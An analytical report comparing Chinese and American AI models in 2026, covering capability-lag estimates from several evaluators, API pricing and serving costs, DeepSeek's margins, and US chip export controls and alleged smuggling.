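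AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models that were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second was a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

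AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adjust its setup to get their best performance. It also considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Still, V4-Pro's lag of five to more than seven months in hacking is reasonably close to the eight months CAISI reports across all fields.

Later that month the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack.

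| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps on "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American model did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models could do more in the test than they would for an ordinary customer.

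The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at general coding. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few good examples. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot spent less effort on hacking than on skills that more customers pay for.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did far better. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models were about equal on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in late October, so the lag was between four and five months. AISI judges that the gap "has broadly held" since July.

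In July, AISI cautioned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, this result suggests that K3.1 Pro repeated the jump in six and a half months. scaling01 forecast that matching Mythos Preview in general ability would take about nine to 14 months, so Chinese progress in hacking would have been faster than the general trend suggested.

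### Epoch AI's longer record

Epoch AI's measurements of the gap cover the longest period. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In practice, this is similar to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

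The four-month figure may be too low. The average gap in the same comparison is 8 points, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months. Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on this scale, even by the most favourable count above. The four-month figure probably depends on how close an open model's score must be for Epoch AI to count it as having caught up.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published an ECI score for K3 or K3.1 Pro. Using results from Epoch AI and Moonshot, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, with a range of 153.9 to 158.2. That puts K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The estimate may be slightly too high because some of the inputs are Moonshot's own scores.

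Epoch AI has published K3's result on the hardest part of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems. According to The Decoder, K3 solved about 39 percent of them, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 percent. K3 trails by this much even though it is newer than DeepSeek V4, so CAISI's mathematics scores don't show that Chinese developers have caught up in the subject. OpenAI had early access to some FrontierMath problems, which could have helped its models but doesn't explain Anthropic's lead.

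### Artificial Analysis's smaller gap

Artificial Analysis has usually ranked Chinese models higher. On its Intelligence Index in July 2026, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored above K3. From K3's score, scaling01 estimated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when compared with the nearest American models, or 2.9 months behind based on trend lines.

The gap looked similarly small when K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index. Opus 5.5 still scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46. The best closed model's lead over the best open one had grown from 3 points to 12, although none of the models had changed.

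For the first time, most of the index (60 percent) consists of tests with private questions or answers. One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. If K3.1 Pro had benefited from training towards public tests, it would be expected to drop on this index.

The new index also tests different skills, so privacy is only part of the explanation. Terminal-Bench Science, in which agents carry out scientific research tasks, now makes up 15 percent of the index. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 25 points on that test. If Artificial Analysis measured a similar difference, this test alone accounts for almost 4 of the 12 points.

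Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to compare models over time (*AI Trends*). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the index to calculate how many days behind open-weight models were when their weights were released.

| Model | Developer's country | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
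| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

K3.1 Pro scored 337, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The lag is 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model is released, it is always shortest on launch day.

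A lag of two or three months could be consistent with a 12-point gap on the Intelligence Index if the best models are improving quickly. By December the best American model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 points on the Progress Index, 31 more than Fable 5.1 had scored three months earlier.

### Why Stanford's 2.7 percent is misleading

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. That percentage has no useful meaning, even though it sounds small. It comes from a difference of 39 points between two ratings of roughly 1,450, and these ratings, like Elo ratings in chess, have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to almost 9 percent, without changing how often either model wins.

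The difference in points does have a meaning. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a lead of 39 points gives a win rate of:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56 percent

People comparing the two models' answers would therefore prefer the American model's about 56 times in 100. That is a modest lead, but this preference rate is more informative than the 2.7 percent figure.

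The percentage can also mislead in the other direction, as Kimi K3's results show. On a leaderboard where people vote on web-page designs, K3 had 1,679 points and Fable 5 had 1,631, which The Decoder described as a wide margin. The 48-point lead is 2.9 percent and corresponds to a win rate of about 57 percent for K3.

A rating based on votes also can't show how many months behind a model is on difficult work, because a model that is better at programming or mathematics gains little when both models answer a simple request well.

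### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates for 2026. All of them look back from the Chinese model's release.

| Source | Chinese model | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some private tests | About 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, using the ECI method | Kimi K3 | General ability | 4.4 to 5.3 |
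| Raschka, using the Progress Index | Kimi K3 | General ability | 3.1 |
| scaling01, using the Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | Mostly agent tasks and coding | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber ranges | 4 to 5 |
| Raschka, using the Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2.1 |

The three estimates for K3 differ by a factor of more than three, mainly because they are based on different tests. In July the Intelligence Index gave most weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths, while the ECI estimate includes FrontierMath. Raschka also counts from the publication of the weights and scaling01 from the announcement 11 days earlier, but this slightly reduces the difference between the estimates.

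CAISI's estimate is the highest partly because it is for an older model. DeepSeek V4 was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by April, but GLM-5.2 did better than V4 on AISI's tests two months later, and K3 did even better.

All these estimates also use release dates, which can hide part of the lag. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before any outside organisation did. Chinese developers test their models internally too, so release dates hide only the extra time that American developers wait before release. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could make the true lag about a month longer than estimated.

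### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The lag has probably shrunk by a few months since early 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already found, from other organisations' data, that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. The best evidence comes from AISI's own hacking tests, where the lag fell from between six and 10 months to between four and seven, because AISI used the same tasks for both estimates. Raschka's figures for the lag also fell, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

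The evidence for a further decline in late 2026 is weaker. AISI found no clear change in hacking between July and December. The 64-day figure for K3.1 Pro comes from tests that include Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model seems to have learned some of the hidden rules.

Forecasts of when Chinese models will catch up depend on the index. In July, scaling01's trend lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on the ECI. An index capped at 100 makes catching up look easier because the leader has less room to improve. scaling01 corrected for this and still found faster progress at Moonshot and Z.ai than at the American companies. Possible explanations include training towards the tests in a popular index, distillation, and the usual advantage of following others.

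The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. The ECI frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. At 6 points a year, the rate for models without such reasoning, the same lag would equal 3.5 points. If American progress speeds up again, Chinese developers will have to improve faster to stay the same number of months behind.

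## Are the models cheaper to use?

DeepSeek's models are among the cheapest in the world to use, but other Chinese models often cost as much as American ones of similar ability. American companies also cut their prices sharply in 2026. By November, American models had the lowest cost at every level of performance, according to Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek's prices appear to cover the cost of running its models, but not of developing them.

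### Price per token and cost per task

A "cheap" model can have a low price per token, a low cost per task (what a customer pays to get a whole job done), or a low cost of serving (what the developer spends on chips and electricity to run it). Few developers publish their cost of serving.

A customer's bill for one task is:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used prices of $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. Suppose a task has 10,000 input tokens and each model writes 20,000 tokens. V4 then costs 8.7 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 9.8 cents. But V4 costs more if it needs over about 23,000 output tokens for the same task, 15 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini. At 30,000 output tokens, V4 costs 12.2 cents.

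Developers also split text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing the cheapest suitable model for each request, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 turned the same prompts into about as many tokens as the GPT models did. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B produced about twice as many, so at half the GPT models' price per token, its input would cost about the same.

Agents send much of the same text back to the model at every step. Developers charge less for this cached input, but the discounts vary widely. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, calculated that rereading 500,000 tokens 100 times would cost $0.15 with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at its lowest rate, $15 with Kimi K3, $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 with Claude Opus 5. K3 costs 100 times as much as V4.1-Flash for cached input, but only 20 times as much for new input and 25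 times as much for output. If both models used the same number of tokens, an agent would cost between 20 and 100 times as much to run on K3.

### How many tokens do the models need?

Chinese models vary too much in how many tokens they use for a general rule. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on its full set of tests, Kimi K2.5 used about 82 million reasoning tokens, similar to other models at its level, while Z.ai's GLM-4.7 used about 160 million.

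Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 21 percent fewer output tokens than K2.6 on the July version of those tests. But on AA-Briefcase, the private test of long office tasks, it found that K3 used 120,000 output tokens per task, compared with 42,000 for K2.6. Moonshot also raised the output price from $4 to $15 per million tokens, so the output for one such task cost about $1.80 with K3 and 17 cents with K2.6. K3 took 56 minutes per task on average, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5.

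American models also vary widely in how many turns they take. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that on AA-Briefcase, Claude Opus 5 took about 103 turns per task and xAI's Grok 4.6 about 53. K3 took 83.

OpenAI's newest models use far fewer tokens than their predecessors. At its maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Lower token use can partly offset higher prices. In *DuoCook* (2026), a test of planning and teamwork based on a cooking game, GPT-6 Astra cost only 17 percent more per game than Claude Opus 5 ($5.41 compared with $4.61), although its list prices are twice as high.

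By November, for every Chinese model there was an American model that scored at least as high without using more output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only OpenAI's models and Claude Fable 5.2 were on the frontier of score against output tokens per task.

Even so, differences in price per token usually matter more than differences in token use. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a test of AI agents, the number of input tokens per run varied only sevenfold. The cheapest model used 2.6 times as many input tokens as GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, but cost about 2 percent as much. In *DuoCook*, Alibaba's small Qwen3.8-27B cost 30 cents per game, one eighteenth as much as Astra. But Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cost 33 cents, so most of the saving came from using a small model rather than a Chinese one.

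### CAISI's cost comparisons

In September 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one of the four American models it had tested, which cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. This shows that customers could find a cheaper American alternative, but not that American models were generally cheaper.

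The result was more favourable to DeepSeek in 2026. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive depending on the benchmark. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that neither did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks nor cost significantly more per token.

This is a reasonable way to find a close competitor, but excluding models by token price is a mistake in a comparison of cost per task, because a model with expensive tokens can still be cheap if it needs few of them. The exclusion can also understate savings. V4 was close to Claude Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, and someone switching from Opus for that work might save far more than 53 percent. The comparison also leaves out money spent on failed attempts, because CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved.

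The prices were a larger problem, because DeepSeek soon changed them. CAISI's report, published on 1 May, used the list price. By 7 May DeepSeek was selling V4 Pro at a 75 percent discount, according to the price tracker *LLM API 公開価格*. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) reports that the company made the cut permanent on 22 May. At the reduced prices, V4 would have cost 65 to 88 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini on each of the seven benchmarks.

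DeepSeek (2026) then announced new prices, effective 16 August, with separate peak and off-peak rates. The table shows the cost of the task with 10,000 input and 20,000 output tokens under each set of prices.

| Model and period | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, list price in April | $1.74 | $3.48 | 8.7 cents |
| V4 Pro, after the May cut | $0.435 | $0.87 | 2.2 cents |
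| V4 Pro, off-peak from August | $0.66 | $1.98 | 4.6 cents |
| V4 Pro, peak from August | $1.32 | $3.96 | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5.4 mini, CAISI's price | $0.75 | $4.50 | 9.8 cents |

The peak rates apply on weekdays from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. An American company working normal office hours would therefore pay the off-peak rate.

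CAISI did not repeat the cost comparison in July, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), so its findings cover only DeepSeek.

### More than 100 times cheaper than what?

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost 3 cents per test, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). Kimi K3 cost 86 cents, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.86 and Claude Fable 5 $3.15. Fable 5 therefore cost more than 100 times as much to run as V4-Flash, even after counting the tokens each model used.

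However, V4-Flash scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, at least nine points below Fable 5. Whether that matters depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a person checks every attempt and the model tries again after each failure, the average cost of a finished job is:

(cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

This example uses made-up success rates of 50 percent for V4-Flash and 60 percent for Fable 5. If checking each attempt costs $5, a finished job costs $10.06 with V4-Flash and $13.58 with Fable 5. If checking costs $30, the job costs $60.06 with V4-Flash and $55.25 with Fable 5. A small difference in ability can therefore outweigh a hundredfold difference in price when checking is expensive. If V4-Flash can't do a job at all, more attempts won't help.

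Customers seem to divide their work between Chinese models and others. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, were Chinese. But Chinese models received the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of work.

Comparing models with similar scores is a fairer test of value. In July, GPT-5.6 Luna, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 all scored 51. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives the cost per task as 21 cents for Luna, 26 cents for Muse Spark and 32 cents for GLM-5.2, so the Chinese model was the most expensive.

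V4-Flash was far cheaper than all of them when it came out two weeks later. Other Chinese developers did not match DeepSeek's extremely low price. In a chart described by Willison, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K2.6 cost about ten times as much as V4-Flash and score the same or lower.

OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80 percent, which would reduce its July cost per task from 21 cents to about 4. DeepSeek's August price increase would have raised V4-Flash's cost per task to 5–8 cents off-peak and about twice that at peak times. The two models therefore probably cost about the same by the autumn. This estimate is rough because on 30 July Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates cost per task. It called the effect slight, but GPT-5.6 Sol's figure rose from $1.04 in mid-July to $1.86 in early August.

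By 17 November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on the cost frontier, so for every Chinese model in the comparison, an American one scored at least as high for the same cost or less. DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash was still very cheap, but it did not have the lowest price per token. Franzen's September price list includes a special "Contributor" rate for Meta's Muse Spark of $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output, compared with $0.15 and $0.60 for V4.1-Flash off-peak.

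The difference in ability also depends on the type of work. In early November, Artificial Analysis gave V4.1-Flash 49 points for strategy and operations, 12 fewer than Claude Opus 5.5, and 37 points for engineering, 28 fewer than Opus.

### Do DeepSeek's prices cover its costs?

Low prices could mean that a developer is selling at a loss to win customers. DeepSeek published evidence against this in March 2025, in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*. Over 24 hours, it used an average of 1,814 H800 chips to serve V3 and R1. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $87,072. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, its revenue would have been $562,027, leaving a profit equal to 545 percent of the cost.

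DeepSeek called this margin theoretical and said its real income was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, people used the website and app for free, and the company gave discounts at night. At V3's standard prices, the same tokens would have brought in about $281,000, so selling 31 percent of them would have covered the chip rent. The calculation leaves out the cost of staff, research and training.

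Later financial reporting by The Information, as summarized by 张, puts the gross margin of DeepSeek's API business at 82.9 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. The reported margin is close to the figure of about 85 percent that corresponds to a profit of 545 percent over cost. DeepSeek still made a loss overall because its revenue was small compared with its spending on development.

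Other Chinese developers probably earn less on each sale. The investment bank UBS estimates that their gross margins on API sales are 20 to 40 percent and their prices are 10 to 20 percent of foreign ones, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*. Together, these estimates imply that running a Chinese model costs 6 to 16 percent of what foreign companies charge. UBS also estimates that leading Chinese providers keep their chips more than 70 percent busy, compared with 40 to 50 percent across the industry. That would cut the cost per token by less than half. The rest of the price gap must come from cheaper electricity and data centres, models that need less computation, or wider margins at American companies.

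### What independent hosts charge

Because DeepSeek's weights are open, other companies can host the model, and their prices help show whether DeepSeek is selling below cost without relying on its accounts. These hosts didn't pay to develop the model, but they must pay for chips and electricity. If many of them charge less than DeepSeek does, DeepSeek is probably not charging less than it costs to run the model.

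| Model | DeepSeek's price, input and output | A host's price, input and output |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, April version | $0.14 and $0.28 | Doubleword: $0.09 and $0.18 |
| V4 Pro, April version | $0.435 and $0.87 | Baidu: $0.171 and $0.341 |
| V4 Pro, August version | $0.66 and $1.98 | Ionstream: $0.149 and $1.48 |

For the April versions, the table shows DeepSeek's last prices before the August increase, and for the August version, it shows the off-peak rate. The hosts' prices come from Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* and two October pages of the tracker ModelIndex, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

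ModelIndex lists 19 hosts for the April version of V4 Pro and 22 for the August one. A large company such as Baidu could subsidise its service to attract cloud customers, but probably not all the cheap hosts are doing so. Some of them may be running a compressed, less accurate version.

The check is weaker for cached input, because hosts charge four to seven times as much for it as DeepSeek does. For example, Doubleword charges $0.02 per million tokens and DeepSeek charges $0.0028. DeepSeek may have better software for storing old text, or it may be selling cached input below cost and making up the difference on output. An agent that rereads a lot of text could therefore be cheaper to run with DeepSeek than with a host whose other prices are lower.

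Host prices also change quickly. On OpenRouter, the input price of the April V4 Pro moved between $0.53 and $0.89 in one week, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). The headline attributes such changes to DeepSeek, but OpenRouter may have been quoting different hosts. Customers can't rely on getting the lowest listed price either. For Qwen3.8-27B, *DuoCook* used the amount OpenRouter billed, because list prices understated the cost when OpenRouter sent requests to more expensive hosts.

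### Why did Moonshot and DeepSeek raise prices?

Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the output price is 3.75 times that of K2.6. Much of the increase is probably due to the model's size. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Artificial Analysis, compared with 32 billion for K2.5, the version before K2.6.

The output price works out to about 14 cents per billion active parameters for K3, 13 for K2.6 (if it is the same size as K2.5) and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, it is only 4 cents off-peak and 8 at peak times. The measure is crude, since memory and network traffic also affect the cost, but DeepSeek is again the exception among Chinese developers.

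A shortage of chips also affects prices. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026 because it lacked computing capacity. In August, the reseller APIYI (2026) told customers it would charge DeepSeek's peak rates all day, because DeepSeek could not always handle the demand and some requests were going to more expensive hosts. DeepSeek already had a high gross margin when it raised its prices, so the increase looks more like an attempt to limit demand at busy times than a response to higher costs. UBS also names computing capacity as the main constraint on Chinese providers.

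### Prices are falling everywhere

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls 2.4-fold in four months and 5.5-fold in eight. A Chinese model that reaches an American model's level four to eight months later should be several times cheaper than the American model was at its release, even if its developer has no special advantage.

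R1 was much cheaper than this trend alone would have made it. Its output price was one twenty-seventh of o1's, only four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI's price may have included a wide margin, but customers still saved a lot.

American companies have since competed harder on price. Besides the 80 percent cut for Luna, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, and Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Liu attributes these decisions to Chinese competition, while OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* emphasises the company's efficiency gains. Both explanations could be right.

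OpenAI's more capable Sol models became cheaper too. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 for input and $30 for output in mid-August, while its successor GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and $10 by the end of September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) puts the newer model's cost at 72 cents per task, 64 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. That is less than the 84 cents Artificial Analysis measured for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August, so Moonshot's price advantage over the Sol models lasted about two months.

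## Which chips were the models trained on, and can that be known?

DeepSeek has named the chips it used to train V3 and R1, and its account is believable. It has not said which chips it used for V4, and Moonshot has not said which it used for Kimi K3. A US official alleges that DeepSeek used Blackwells, the successors to Nvidia's Hopper chips, despite a US ban on exporting them to China, but has given no evidence. Huawei says its own chips did part of the training for the smaller V4 model. Both claims could be true, but outsiders can't yet check either.

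### The export rules, 2022 to 2026

The first US limits on AI chips for China, in October 2022, applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has links less than half as fast. In October 2023 the US dropped the link-speed condition, which extended the limits to the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has full-speed links but only about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed.

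The rules now measure arithmetic speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed within a server, GB per second | Sales to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Until 2022 |
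| H100 | 16,000 | 900 | Never |
| H800 | 16,000 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Until April 2025 |
| H200 | 16,000 | 900 | Never |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Never |

The Trump administration halted Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025, then assured the company three months later that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to China for a 25 percent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports.

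The rule followed on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had until then presumed it would refuse such sales. It now considers each application separately if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but the B200 exceeds them. The exporter must also show that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

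Few H200s reached China at first. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle. In August it let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips each company could buy under its US licence had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

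Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans for more. She gave no reason. The same article says that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. At roughly $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only about 80,000, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

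DeepSeek released the V4 preview in April and Moonshot unveiled K3 three days after Kessler spoke, so H200s that Nvidia shipped to China under the new licences can't have played much part in training either of the disputed models.

### What DeepSeek disclosed and what it may own

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, have access to about 50,000 Hopper chips for all their work, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. This is consistent with DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s for V3, which would be only about a fifth of the H800s in the estimate. SemiAnalysis adds that the two companies keep the chips in several places.

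DeepSeek could also have bought the H800s legally, since Nvidia was allowed to sell them in China until October 2023, more than a year before V3 came out. Patel and colleagues say this delay in the export controls was the key to DeepSeek building such a large cluster.

Technical details in the V3 report support DeepSeek's claim that it trained the model on H800s. An H800's links can carry 200 gigabytes per second in each direction and an H100's can carry 450, so the 160 that DeepSeek measured within a server fits the H800. V3 also sends each token to at most four servers, a limit that depends on that speed. A company with H100s could have invented the measurement, but it would have had little reason to design its model around slower links than it had.

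Patel and colleagues point out that the estimated 50,000 chips are not all H100s, contrary to what Alexandr Wang had said. If the 30,000 chips that were neither H800s nor H100s were all H20s, they would add only as much arithmetic capacity as about 4,500 H100s. The whole stock would then be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s for training, or about half the capacity of 50,000 H100s. H20s are more useful for serving customers, because they have more memory than H100s and can read it faster.

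SemiAnalysis's estimate includes 10,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia could never sell to China without a licence. If the estimate is right, those chips were either outside China or had reached it in breach of the export rules. SemiAnalysis doesn't say which in the public part of its article.

### The alleged Blackwell smuggling

The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (December 2025) reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, citing six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. They said buyers had first installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies that develop server equipment inspected the installations before they were dismantled. Dealers then allegedly moved the parts through customs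 under false pretences and reassembled the servers in China. The Decoder adds that the smugglers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips because they are easier to transport than larger systems.

Nvidia called the report "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. The company said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about "phantom data centers" built to deceive it, but that it follows up any report of smuggling. Nvidia could honestly say it knew of no such smuggling even if it had happened. Nvidia also had an interest in the outcome, because the US had just agreed to let it sell H200s to China.

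In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (February 2026), an unnamed senior US government official repeated the main allegation, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek's next major model was V4. The official wouldn't say how the government got this information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy objected to "expansive use of export controls" without addressing the allegation.

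It is unclear whether the official is a second, independent source. The government may have intelligence of its own, or it may have spoken to some of the same people as The Information. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove "technical indicators" of American chips from the model. This makes the claim harder to test, because the absence of such indicators from the released model would not show whether DeepSeek had used Blackwells.

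DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether they were under export bans, according to *DeepSeek Previews AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips*. When it released the V4 preview, it did not disclose which processors it had used for training, Baptista and Wang (2026) reported for Reuters.

V4's size doesn't show which chips it was trained on either, because DeepSeek could have used its older ones. At V3's training speed, pre-training V4-Pro would take about 7.9 million H800 hours. That is 33 days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek, or a little over five months on V3's original cluster. By comparison, 3,000 Blackwells would need about seven weeks if each were 2.25 times as fast as an H800. Training V4 on the older chips would, however, have left fewer of them for experiments and customers.

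### Chips rented outside China

Chinese developers can also use chips located in other countries over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes this as an established business. One company, Megaspeed International, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies. TechSpot doesn't connect Megaspeed to any particular model, so its account is evidence that Chinese companies had access to such chips, but not that DeepSeek or Moonshot trained on them.

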